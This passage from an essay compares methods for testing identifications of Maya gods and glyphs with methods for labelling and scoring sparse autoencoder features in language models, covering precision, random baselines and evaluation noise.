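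Taube's series of maize gods with turtles is harder to dismiss. An Olmec pendant from about the sixth century BC has the head of an infant maize god on a turtle's shell. In a mural at San Bartolo, in Guatemala, from around 100 BC, the Maize God dances inside a turtle. He comes out of a cracked shell on Late Classic pottery, and his head sits on a turtle in a small sculpture from Mayapan, in Yucatan, made in the last centuries before the Spanish arrived. Storytellers in Veracruz still tell of a turtle that carries a maize god. With examples from so many periods, an unnoticed change of meaning is much less likely than it is between one vase and one book. The modern examples are also stories about maize, told in words rather than pictures.

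Taube also reports that the form of the Maize God that dominates Classic art nearly disappeared after the cities collapsed in the ninth century, which is one of the points where Kubler expected a break. Another art historian, Terence Grieder, concluded that scholars can't assume either continuity or disjunction and have to check each case. This seems right. Kubler's warning is useful, but it isn't a reason to stop using the Popol Vuh.

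### The Maize God

In November 1982, Nicholas Hellmuth gave a talk at Yale about a young man with a long, flattened head who appears on many Maya vases. Several early twentieth-century scholars had already identified figures like him as a maize god, but by the 1980s this idea was out of fashion. Taube thought its association with an outdated picture of the Maya as peaceful farmers had made it unpopular, and he revived it in 1985.

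Some of Taube's evidence was visual resemblance. The young man often has a shaved strip across his head, with a fringe below it and a tuft on top. Taube compared the fringe to the husk of a maize cob and the tuft to the silk. This is weak evidence on its own, since someone looking for a resemblance to a plant could find one in many hairstyles. But a painted book from central Mexico shows a maize cob with a face and silk for hair, and the Aztecs had a word that compared the shaved heads of certain youths to ears of corn.

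The name glyph is better evidence, and it doesn't depend on the Popol Vuh. It is a young man's head with a curl in it, and elsewhere maize leaves grow out of the same curl. Maya scribes could also write a number as the head of a god, and for eight they usually drew a head with maize growing from it. At Bonampak, Quirigua and Copan, they sometimes drew the young man's head instead. The two heads also replace each other in one position in the Primary Standard Sequence. If scribes could swap the heads without changing the number, the heads probably belong to the same god or to very similar ones.

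Later discoveries came close to testing Taube's label on held-out cases. In the late 1980s, archaeologists found a mural at Cacaxtla, in central Mexico, in which every ear on a maize plant is this god's head. A bowl from a royal burial at Calakmul has the same head at the top of a maize stalk. In 2005, David Stuart read the god's name as *ixim*, a word for maize grain in many Mayan languages.

Taube also proposed that the Maize God was an early version of Hun Hunahpu, the Twins' father, but there is much less evidence for this label. He thought the glyphs did not name the god as Hun Hunahpu, so he argued from similar episodes. In the Popol Vuh, the lords of Xibalba cut off the father's head and put it in a gourd tree. On a vase in Guatemala City, the Maize God's head is in a cacao tree. Taube suggested that the K'iche' version has a gourd tree because its name, *tzimah*, sounds like *tzimiy*,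 "corn silk". But if a pun can explain why the trees differ, the kind of tree is a weak test of whether the two figures are the same.

The best evidence for the family connection is a codex-style plate. The Maize God rises from a split turtle shell with a Headband God on each side, one of whom seems to be watering him from a jar. All three have name glyphs, so we know the painter thought they belonged in one scene, but the names don't show that he is their father.

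The Popol Vuh also doesn't fully match the plate. In the book, the Twins reassemble their uncle, Seven Hunahpu. Coe attributed this to a scribe's error. In the same article, he criticised a rival theory about the Twins for needing two corruptions in the text. His own explanation needed only one, but he was still correcting the story to match the picture it was supposed to explain.

### The pair with headbands

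Coe's argument that the Headband Gods are the Twins starts with the calendar. The last of the twenty named days in the Maya 260-day count is Ahau. Classic scribes often wrote it as a young man's head with a headband and a spot on the cheek, like one of the pair on the vases. In K'iche', the same day is called Hunahpu, so Coe concluded that the spotted god was Hunahpu.

On the pottery, this god's name is the number one followed by the spotted head. This is a small problem because "One Ahau" in K'iche' would be Hun Hunahpu, the father's name. An explanation that Coe takes from the translator Dennis Tedlock may solve it. In that explanation, Hunahpu already means "One Blowgunner", so a Classic name containing "one" might suit the son as well.

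The evidence for Xbalanque is weaker. The second Headband God has a patch of jaguar skin on his lower face, and so does the head that scribes used for the number nine and for his name. The *balan* in Xbalanque means "jaguar". This is a reasonable match, but jaguars are very common in Maya art, and much of the reason for identifying him as Xbalanque is that he appears next to Hunahpu.

The two gods' actions also fit the Popol Vuh. In it, a huge bird called Seven Macaw boasts that he is the sun. When the bird comes to eat the fruit of his favourite tree, Hunahpu shoots him in the jaw with a blowgun, and the bird tears off Hunahpu's arm. A codex-style vase shows the spotted god aiming a blowgun at a great bird in a tree. On Stela 25 at Izapa, near the Pacific coast, a one-armed man stands near a similar bird. Sculptors carved the stela more than a thousand years before anyone wrote down the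 Popol Vuh.

The torn-off arm is the most convincing detail, because few stories include one. Coe adds that three researchers recognised the scene independently, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since scholars who have all read the same book can easily see the same thing in a picture.

Floyd Lounsbury proposed the rival theory that the Twins were two gods named in the inscriptions at Palenque. The only picture he relied on was a vase scene that he thought showed one Twin sacrificing the other. Coe replied that nobody had found the god Lounsbury called Hunahpu shown with a blowgun, playing ball or reviving the Maize God. Coe's challenge was fair, and the disagreement shows that the Popol Vuh could lead two good scholars to identify the Twins with different gods.

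| Identification | Evidence from names | Evidence from likeness or action |
|---|---|---|
| Young man with a shaved strip as the Maize God | strong: his head replaces a maize-topped head, and his name reads *ixim* | hair like a cob; heads on maize plants |
| Maize God as the Twins' father | none that is secure | severed head in a tree; scenes with the Twins |
| Spotted Headband God as Hunahpu | good: his head is the day that the K'iche' call Hunahpu | shoots a great bird with a blowgun |
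| Jaguar-skin Headband God as Xbalanque | moderate: a jaguar-marked head, and "jaguar" in the K'iche' name | appears as Hunahpu's partner |
| Great bird as Seven Macaw | none | position in a tree; the shooting; the torn-off arm at Izapa |

### Many stories instead of one

Oswaldo Chinchilla Mazariegos accepts that later myths are useful but doesn't treat the Popol Vuh as the authoritative version. He thinks ancient Maya towns had many versions of each story, as modern Maya towns do, and that the K'iche' authors wrote down an unusual one. He therefore doesn't expect a character on a vase to exactly match one in the book.

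The Mexican historian Alfredo López Austin separated the plot details of a myth, which change with every telling, from its "nodal subjects", the underlying themes that stay fairly stable. Using López Austin's method, Chinchilla Mazariegos compares stories from across Mesoamerica to find these themes, then looks for them in groups of similar pictures.

Teeth are a good example. In the Popol Vuh, the Twins give Seven Macaw a toothache, pretend to be healers and pull out his teeth. In a modern Q'eqchi' story, the sun gives a toothache to the lord who has taken his wife, then disguises himself as a healer and puts the lord to sleep. In a Mixtec story from Guerrero, in southern Mexico, the sun and moon heroes kill a serpent with seven mouths. They then put a powerful woman to sleep, and the moon hero removes the teeth from her vagina. The characters differ, but in each story the future sun defeats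 an enemy by trickery, and teeth are involved. Chinchilla Mazariegos takes the shared theme to be the defeat of monsters who stood in the way of the sun and moon.

He also doubts that the Maize God was the Twins' father. In many Mesoamerican versions, the son tries to bring his father back to life and fails, which explains why people die. This doesn't much resemble the god's rising from the turtle. In some versions, the father turns into a deer, and several vases show the Headband Gods with a deer in a shroud. Coe had called the deer's role an unsolved problem, and the Popol Vuh didn't help explain it. A larger collection of stories at least gives scholars a possible explanation to test.

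The more general a theme is, the easier it is to find. Many places that had no contact with the Maya have stories about young heroes beating monsters, so the toothache is better evidence of a connection than the victory is. Scholars who use this method therefore still need some odd, specific details, even though these are the parts of a story that change most easily.

### One vase, two methods

The Ten Gods Vase, which Coe published and named, has three pairs of figures. In one, a god with an axe stands behind a fat animal with two insects on its back. In another, the old god Itzamna talks to a dog. In the last, the spotted Headband God points his blowgun at a vulture.

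Coe thought the fat animal was a bloated deer. H. E. M. Braakhuis then connected the animal with the same Q'eqchi' story of the sun's missing wife, who has gone to live with the chief of the vultures. To reach her, the sun hides inside a dead deer and sends a blowfly to attract vultures, which carry him to their town. The vase shows a bloated animal, insects and a vulture, so the match looks impressive. The animal's head is wrong for a deer, but Braakhuis suggested that it was the puma head of the sun, looking out of the carcass.

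Thompson had rescued his reading of the Río Hondo vase in much the same way. The animal he called a deer didn't look like one, so he proposed that it was part deer and part hidden hero. Scholars later found a similar vase on which the corresponding animal is probably an armadillo.

Chinchilla Mazariegos started from other vases. On one codex-style vase, an insect lies on the back of a fat animal while the rain god Chahk prepares to hit it with an axe. The god with the axe on the Ten Gods Vase is also Chahk. An eroded vase shows an insect on a similar animal with a jaguar's head, and on a small bowl the animal is clearly a tapir. The insects mostly lie on their backs with their arms and legs bent, as human babies do in Maya art.

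These vases show that the animal is not a deer, which removes the detail that linked the scene to the Q'eqchi' story. The animal may be a "tapir jaguar", a creature named in captions on other vessels, although it lacks the usual jaguar paws and tail. Chinchilla Mazariegos also points to a group of vases on which Chahk is about to strike a baby jaguar on a mountain, and to the preference in highland Mexico for sacrificing children to the rain gods. He concludes that the scene comes from a longer story about Chahk whose plot nobody knows.

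This answer is less satisfying than Braakhuis's but better supported. His explanation covered the whole vase, but he misidentified the animal on it.

### From a good guess to evidence

The successful labels had help from outside the story. The Popol Vuh suggested that Hunahpu might be on the vases, and the name of a day picked out which young man he was. A simple way to express this is with odds:

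$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if the label is right})}{P(\text{evidence if the label is wrong})}$$

A later story can raise the prior odds that a label is correct, but to work out the fraction on the right, we still need to know how often the evidence would turn up even if the label were wrong.

Suppose that, after reading the Popol Vuh, we think there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a certain young man on a vase is a Twin. If he is richly dressed, and 90% of Twins and 60% of other young men are too, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5, which raises the probability to only 27%. If instead he has the spotted name glyph, which 50% of Twins but only 1% of other young men have, the odds rise by a factor of 50, to 12.5 to 1, or about 93%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Coe learned so little from the many examples of handsome young men he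 collected in 1973.

A later story is therefore worth trying when we have some sign that people in the right region knew it, or something like it, at an earlier date. The 1543 dance and the stela at Izapa provide that sign for the Twins. A match counts as evidence only if it rests on a detail that would be surprising if the label were wrong, such as a name, a torn-off arm or a new find that fits without adjustment. Scholars also have to identify the objects in the picture before they consult the story, or they will see a deer because the story has one.

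### The Golden Gate Bridge

People who label neural features also use knowledge from outside the model. When they read a feature's top-activating examples, they look for a concept they already have, such as bridges, verbs or French. Their guesses come from these concepts, as Coe's came from the Popol Vuh, and the obvious guess is sometimes right.

The best-known case is the feature that Templeton and colleagues named after the Golden Gate Bridge. They had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rate how well the label fitted about 1,000 of the feature's activations, from 0 (irrelevant to the whole passage) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text that activated the feature). Strong activations consistently got high ratings. Weaker ones fitted less well and included some on text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments.

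The researchers then tried the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several other languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every example they showed, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had trained only on text. So the label can't just mean the English words "Golden Gate Bridge".

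Finally, they set the feature to ten times its highest normal activation, and Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. This was a separate check on the label, since nobody had used the model's output to choose it, but such a large increase is limited evidence about ordinary behaviour.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Aizi (2024) objected that the feature's label gives a false sense of security. Aizi estimated by eye from the published graph that the label fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations, and that a typical activation has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already noted that the largest activations have the most effect on the model, which partly answers the objection.

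Both points can be true. Suppose a feature is active 100 times, at a strength of 20 on ten mentions of the bridge and at a strength of 1 on ninety other things. The label covers 10% of the activations but

$$\frac{10 \times 20}{10 \times 20 + 90 \times 1} \approx 69\%$$

of the total activation. "Golden Gate Bridge" is then a good label for the feature when it is strongly active and a poor one for the rest of the time. There is also a gap in the evidence, which Templeton and colleagues acknowledge. They did not measure rigorously how often text about the bridge fails to activate the feature. And they chose this feature because it was easy to interpret, so its success is no guide to how often obvious labels are right.

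Human concepts have one advantage over the Popol Vuh as a source of labels. Claude learned from text by people who knew about the bridge, whereas no Classic painter had read a K'iche' book. It would be odd if a model trained on so much human writing had no features for famous human things. But it may also have features that people have no ready word for. The "transit infrastructure" feature responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, and weakly to instructions about which holes to put a machine's parts through. Perhaps it represents getting through or across things more than transport. Or the weak activations may be noise, which the researchers think is common.

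Comparing many cases helps here too, as it did with the Ten Gods Vase. Another of Claude's features responded to a Python program with "right" misspelled as "rihgt". Templeton and colleagues labelled the feature "errors in code" rather than "typos", because it stayed inactive when the same misspelling appeared in ordinary English directions and was active on programs that divided by zero but had no spelling mistakes. They suspect that many other features represent particular kinds of error.

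## Testing a label on new cases and against chance

The misspelling in ordinary English directions was a useful test because the labels "typos" and "errors in code" predicted different results. In 1960 Tatiana Proskouriakoff used a similar test on the human figures on Maya monuments. Her label and the accepted one made different predictions, which she could check without being able to read the inscriptions.

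### Priests or kings

For much of the early twentieth century, leading Mayanists thought that the figures on the monuments were priests or gods and that the inscriptions were about the calendar and the sky. This fitted the parts they could read, mostly dates. Gerardo Aldana, who studies Maya astronomy, told UC Santa Barbara that the archaeologists who recorded the monuments were looking only for astronomical patterns. They took the number of days between two dates and tried to match it to the cycle of a planet or the moon. This test is weak because a match is easy to find. A lunar month lasts 29 or 30 days, so every interval is within about 15 days of a whole number of months, and a scholar who also tries Venus, Mars and eclipses will usually find a closer match.

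Proskouriakoff studied more than 40 stelae (upright carved stones) at Piedras Negras, in Guatemala. According to Archaeology's *Translating Maya History*, they fall into seven series, each beginning with a stela that shows a richly dressed person sitting on a cushion in a niche, with footprints climbing a ladder below. An early date comes with a sign that scholars nicknamed the upended frog. A later date, shortly before the niche stela went up, comes with a sign like a head bandaged for toothache. Proskouriakoff proposed that the frog marked a birth and the toothache sign marked the day that person took the throne, which would make the figure in the niche a new king.

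People usually summarize her evidence by saying that no series is longer than a human life, but this fact alone is weaker evidence than it sounds. The stelae cover about 190 years, so the seven series average 27 years. If we cut 190 years into seven pieces at random, all seven would be shorter than 70 years about 56% of the time.

The births put her theory to a much harder test. The gap between the frog date and the later toothache date had to be a plausible age for an heir to take the throne. The time from the frog date to the ruler's last monument had to fit within one life. She also argued that certain counts of twenty-year periods beside rulers' names ran from the first date in the series, which anyone could check by subtraction. An accession dated before the ruler's birth, or a monument he put up at age 130, would have been a serious problem for her theory. The calendar theory gave no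 reason to expect any of these limits, since priests could have recorded the movements of Venus for centuries.

An earlier correction to one date makes the result more convincing. Morley had dated Stela 14, one of the niche monuments, to AD 800, which would have put it at the end of its series instead of the beginning. According to the Penn Museum, Thompson in 1943 changed the date to 761, and Linton Satterthwaite confirmed the new reading with studio-quality photographs. Thompson was a leading supporter of the calendar theory and made the change 17 years before Proskouriakoff's paper, so he can't have done it to help her.

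The best test of Proskouriakoff's labels came from other cities. She had made the labels from Piedras Negras, so Yaxchilan, Tikal, Copan, Palenque and other sites provided held-out cases. Scholars looked for the same kinds of dates and signs at these sites and worked out the lives and reigns of rulers, often without being able to pronounce the signs. Epigraphers now read the frog sign as a verb meaning "to be born".

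The calendar theory was partly right, because Maya kings put up many monuments to mark the ends of calendar periods. But its supporters mistakenly thought the monuments recorded little else.

### Wars timed by Venus

Some Maya texts are about planets. CASW's *The Stargazers* describes how Ernst Förstemann recognised a Venus table in a Maya book from the intervals between its dates, though he couldn't read the glyphs. Venus has a cycle of about 584 days, in which it appears as the morning star, disappears, returns as the evening star and disappears again. One Maya verb for war contains a star, and scholars call it the "star war" glyph. It was reasonable to ask whether kings had timed these wars by Venus.

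Aldana (2006), in *Agency and the “Star War” Glyph*, objects that the studies from the previous twenty years that linked the “star war” verb to Venus all relied on statistics or simple numerical coincidence. Aldana argues that the images that first suggested the link are unstable evidence, and also challenges it using the histories of the rulers who fought the wars.

The argument about images also affects the statistics. The sign in the verb is a star, and the Maya called Venus the "great star". If the star isn't Venus, scholars have no more reason to compare the war dates with Venus than with Jupiter, Mars or the moon. A scholar who tries all four has four opportunities to find a chance match.

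Even with Venus alone, the number of matches depends on the rules. Suppose there are 20 war dates (an invented number), and a date counts as a match if it falls within three days of any of the four moments when Venus appears or disappears. Each moment covers seven days, so the chance that a random date matches is

$$\frac{4 \times 7}{584} \approx 4.8\%$$

We should then expect about one match among the 20 dates by chance, and five or more only about 0.2% of the time. Now suppose any date in the evening-star period counts as a match. The Maya table gives this period 250 days, so a random date matches 43% of the time, and we should expect eight or nine matches by chance. Because five matches would be strong evidence under the strict rule but no evidence under the loose one, scholars need to choose the rule before they look at the dates.

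Battles that scribes recorded with other verbs would be a better baseline than random days. If armies fought mostly in the dry season, the war dates would cluster within the year for that reason alone. Five Venus cycles take almost exactly eight years (2,920 days), so two wars in the same month eight years apart fall at about the same point in the Venus cycle, even if neither king timed his war by Venus. If the battles recorded with other verbs match Venus as often as the star wars do, the matches would not be evidence about what the star in the verb means.

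The scene and text on a little-known Late Classic vase suggest instead that the verb refers to a myth in which gods of war defeat the Maize God by sending a flood. Kings could still have timed such wars by Venus, but the star in the verb would be weaker evidence that they did.

Proskouriakoff and the Venus theorists both worked from the intervals between dates. A single impossible age for a ruler could have disproved her theory, but when a war doesn't match the cycle of Venus, a supporter of the Venus theory can say that the king didn't time that war by the planet.

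### How to score a feature's label

We can also use a feature's label to make predictions about new cases. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) treat a label as a classifier. Someone with only the label should be able to tell which passages activate the feature.

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to the word "stop" when it comes after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It has perfect sensitivity (also called recall), because every passage that activates the feature fits the label. But it has low precision, because most passages that fit the label don't activate the feature. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, so it has high precision and low sensitivity. A third measure, specificity, is the share of non-activating passages that don't fit the label.

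Another language model usually acts as the judge. There are three common methods:

| Method | What the judge receives | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | the label and a text | predicts the activation on each token, which researchers correlate with the real activations |
| Detection | the label and several passages | picks the passages that activate the feature |
| Fuzzing | the label and passages with some tokens marked | decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature |

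Simulation is the oldest method and the most expensive. In 2024 EleutherAI estimated its cost at $4,700 per million features with GPT-4o mini, compared with $125 for detection or fuzzing. It also favours broad labels, since a judge who predicts activity on every "stop" can still get a high correlation.

Detection and fuzzing can catch different mistakes. Paulo and colleagues point out that a label that names the right word but not the right context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. But in EleutherAI's early tests, the judge was very bad at noticing when the wrong tokens were marked, which is the main thing fuzzing is meant to test.

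The scores are also noisy, as van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They scored the same features repeatedly, changing one thing at a time, such as the collection of text, the random draw of passages, the model that wrote the label or the wording of the label. They then measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features, with 1 meaning all of it. Detection was the most stable method overall. In the two models they studied, it reached 0.75 and 0.85 when they changed the model that wrote the labels, but only 0.18 and 0.07 when they drew new passages from the same collection. The ten features with the best detection scores in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random selections would. Fuzzing was unreliable even when they only reworded the labels.

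Averages over many features were much steadier. In the smaller model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. These scores are therefore more reliable for a large group of features than for any one of them. Even so, a difference of 0.03 between two averages may only reflect the choice of text.

### Why 90% can be a bad score

Most of these tests use similar numbers of activating and non-activating passages. This balance makes them much easier than real use, because features rarely activate. Paulo and colleagues say activating passages make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text for each feature.

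Take a more common feature, one that is active in 0.1% of passages, and give it a label with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. On a balanced test with 50 passages of each kind, the judge gets 45 of each right, so the label scores 90%. Here is what happens when someone uses the same label on a million ordinary passages:

| | Fit the label | Don't fit the label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate the feature | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
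| Don't activate the feature | 99,900 | 899,100 | 999,000 |
| Total | 100,800 | 899,200 | 1,000,000 |

The precision is

$$\frac{900}{100{,}800} \approx 0.9\%$$

The feature is active in fewer than 1 in 100 passages that fit the label.

To reach even 50% precision, the label could have at most 900 false alarms, which requires a specificity of 99.91%. Fifty non-activating passages are too few to measure this. A label with 98% specificity has a 36% chance ($0.98^{50}$) of getting all fifty right, but its precision on the million passages would be only about 4%.

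Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran into this problem with a real network in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. If labels describe features well enough, a language model given only the text and the labels should be able to replace part of the network. Paulo and Belrose used a transcoder, a relative of the SAE trained to approximate one step of the network's calculation. It had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. Llama 3 8B used the text and each label to predict how strongly the feature should respond, and they put these predictions back into the network in place of the real activations.

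With a specificity of 99%, Llama would have predicted about 320 active features, ten times the true number. They measured a specificity of about 80%, which would mean more than 6,500 false alarms. They rescaled the predictions so that each feature was active about as often as it should be. Even then, the network performed about as badly as when they replaced the transcoder's output with zeros. Labels with high detection scores did have better sensitivity and specificity than labels with low ones, but they still couldn't do what a complete set of accurate labels could.

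### Scores that miss bad labels

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether common scores can detect a bad label. They started with the correct list of examples for a concept. In one test they randomly deleted half of them, to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the other they added an equal number of wrong examples, to imitate a label that is too broad. Any useful score should fall in both tests. A score passed if it fell by a small but noticeable amount for more than 90% of units, in both real and idealised networks.

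Five of the 18 scores passed:

| Result | Scores |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, area under the precision–recall curve |
| Often miss labels that are too broad | recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation on "top-and-random" samples |
| Often miss labels that are too narrow | precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, mean activation difference |
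| Often miss both | accuracy, Spearman correlation |

Two other scores, AUC and balanced accuracy, gave mixed results. AUC is the chance that a judge ranks a random activating passage above a random non-activating one. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the label in the example above would score 90%.

Balanced accuracy fails because it barely drops when the label for a rare feature is too broad. Suppose a feature is active in 0.1% of passages and has a perfect label. If the label is broadened to also cover an equal number of wrong passages, its precision drops from 100% to 50%. But the extra passages are only about 0.1% of the non-activating ones, so specificity drops only to 99.9% and balanced accuracy to 99.95%. When Oikarinen and colleagues used idealised units that were active on more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall detected the labels that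 were too broad. Most of the failures came from rare concepts, and most SAE features are rare.

These results affect the usual versions of all three methods. Researchers often report detection and fuzzing results as AUC or balanced accuracy. For simulation, they usually use a "top-and-random" sample, in which half the passages are among the feature's strongest and half are random. Correlation identified overly broad labels for 99.9% of the units in real networks on an ordinary sample, but for only 60% on a top-and-random sample.

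Oikarinen and colleagues also warn about tests that use text written to fit the label. Such text covers only some of the passages that would activate the feature, so the tests favour labels that are too narrow. This is a problem for SAGE and SAEExplainer, which both used such text to choose between labels.

One solution is to use a more realistic sample, but this takes a lot of text for a rare feature. Another, which needs less text, is to use hard negatives, which are sentences similar to the activating ones that don't activate the feature. A random passage probably doesn't contain the word "stop", so the broad label correctly predicts that the feature won't activate. "The bus will stop here" is a much better test. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) use hard negatives in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. They note that machine-made labels tend to be too broad,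 and they found that hard negatives expose biases in existing labelling methods. A score on hard negatives is mainly useful for finding where a label fails. It isn't an estimate of precision in ordinary text either, because the test contains far more near misses than ordinary text does.

Hard negatives can also separate a label's subject from things that usually accompany it. A feature that is more active on worked solutions than on other text may be responding to words like "therefore", which are common in worked solutions, rather than to reasoning. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) inserted tokens into text to test whether the tokens alone could activate such features, and used a language model to search for counterexamples. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, a summary of the same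 research, concludes that SAEs can favour cues that occur alongside reasoning in the settings studied.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Suppose an epigrapher doesn't realise that the writing on a vase is pseudo-glyphs, and translates it into a fluent text about the underworld. We would then have less reason to be impressed by the epigrapher's fluent translations of real texts.

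Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on language models. They trained SAEs on the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. In many settings, including with the largest model, labels for the random versions scored about as well as labels for the trained model.

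In another version, the researchers took a trained model and replaced each token's numbers with new random ones every time the token appeared. Scores on this noise fell to near chance, so the labelling model wasn't just writing labels that would fit anything.

This probably happened because the random networks were still processing real text. Every "dog" starts as the same list of numbers, and a random network scrambles that list in much the same way each time, so an SAE can still find a feature for "dog". The label "the word 'dog'" is then accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned.

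Heap and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how many different tokens each feature responded to. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract things. In the random networks, features in later layers mostly still responded to one or a few tokens. The usual scores don't measure this difference.

Trained networks did score better in some settings. The difference was larger in the smaller Pythia models, and earlier researchers had found a clear difference in one-layer networks. SAEs also found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones. The record of a game has no token for a knight fork, so a network probably has to learn something about chess before it can have a feature for one. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs find nothing extra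 in trained networks.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained the SAE normally. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. They also tested SAEs on artificial data whose correct features they knew.

For the artificial data, they chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each example was a sum of about 20 of these directions, with different strengths. They trained four kinds of SAE on the examples and gave each the correct number of features and the correct average number of active features. They counted a true feature as found if the SAE had a direction very close to it.

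In the simplest version, all 3,200 features were equally common. Three of the four kinds of SAE reproduced about 67% of the variance in the data but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, found three. The fourth kind, TopK, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four kinds reproduced about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

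The earlier toy case had two perfect copies of the same activity, so the quality of a copy can't show which features are real. TopK almost solved the simplest version of the task, so we also can't blame the three failures on the task being impossible. But the artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike features in real networks, and TopK had no similar advantage when the researchers compared SAEs with random baselines on a real language model.

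The part of an SAE that determines when features are active is the encoder, and the part that holds their directions is the decoder. Korznikov and colleagues made three baselines:

- a frozen decoder, with random directions that never change, so that the SAE learns only when to use them
- a soft-frozen decoder, with directions that can move up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points
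- a frozen encoder, in which each feature responds to a random pattern, and the SAE learns only the threshold for responding and the direction to add

They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on three tasks. For interpretability, GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features from their top-activating passages, and another copy of the model used each label to separate 50 passages that activated the feature from 50 that did not. Trained SAEs scored 0.90 and the best baseline 0.87. For sparse probing, the researchers looked for the single feature that best recognised a concept, such as a positive review. Trained SAEs scored 0.72 and the best baseline 0.69, while guessing would score 0.50. For causal editing, they changed features to make the model, for example, place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. Trained SAEs scored 0.72 and the best baseline 0.73.

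These are surprisingly small differences. But each comparison uses the best baseline for that task, and no single baseline did well on everything. For BatchTopK in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
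| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The interpretability result is less damaging than it looks. The test only covers when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder. The frozen-decoder and soft-frozen-decoder versions both have trained encoders, so it isn't very surprising that their features are easy to label. The relevant baseline is the frozen encoder. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, though that is still a lot for features that respond to random patterns.

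The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom to learn than its name suggests. A direction of length one can keep 0.8 of its random starting direction and point the remaining 0.6 somewhere useful, since

$$0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$$

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting close enough to a particular real feature to reach it. Their calculation is right, but a direction could still help represent the feature by moving partway towards it. They also tried a stricter limit on movement, which left only about 0.31 for learning. The probing score then fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. These losses are small, so the extra freedom to move probably explains only part of the result.

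The causal editing scores need a different baseline. Each score averages two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. A method that changes nothing should get about 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. This seems to have happened in one of the Llama 3 8B runs, where a frozen decoder reproduced none of the variance and did no better than guessing at probing, but scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The frozen decoder's 0.55 in the table is therefore poor, while the soft-frozen decoder's 0.73 matches the trained SAE.

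### What defenders of SAEs can reply

The trained SAEs outperformed the baselines in most comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 statistical tests on each measure, across different baselines, layers and models. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 tests of variance reproduced, 21 of the tests of probing and 20 of the tests of causal editing. Each test used only three training runs, so some of the differences that were not significant may also be real. In a later layer of Gemma, one trained SAE scored 0.81 on probing, while its best baseline scored 0.74. The interpretability comparison used a single run, and the difference between 0.87 and 0.90 is about as large as the changes that van der Ben and colleagues saw when they changed only the collection of text.

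Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". This seems fair, since their results show that a high interpretability score isn't good evidence that an SAE has found the right features, but not that trained features are random. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new kind of SAE and reporting the difference on each measure.

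Another reply is that poor labels cause some of the bad scores. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested the features directly, without labels. They showed people five passages, four that activated a feature and one that didn't, and asked them to find the odd one out. People chose correctly 64% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. This rose to 78% when the four passages were ones that activated the feature most strongly. People scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on only one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results agreed closely with theirs.

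This is good evidence that people can see a pattern in many features even without a label, but it comes from only 105 features of a small model, and the researchers tested only themselves. It also doesn't answer Heap and colleagues, because a feature for the word "dog" in a random network would make a very easy puzzle. This test needs the same random baselines as the other tests.

Some researchers who work with SAEs think that probing is the wrong test because it selects features automatically and never uses what people understand about them. In a fairer test, a person would read the labels and remove the features that track something irrelevant, such as authors' names when the classifier is meant to identify good reviews. The researchers would then check whether the classifier works better on a new kind of text. If the labels were no better than random ones, removing features based on them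 shouldn't help.

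## Chemical residues and interventions: checking what a thing held or does

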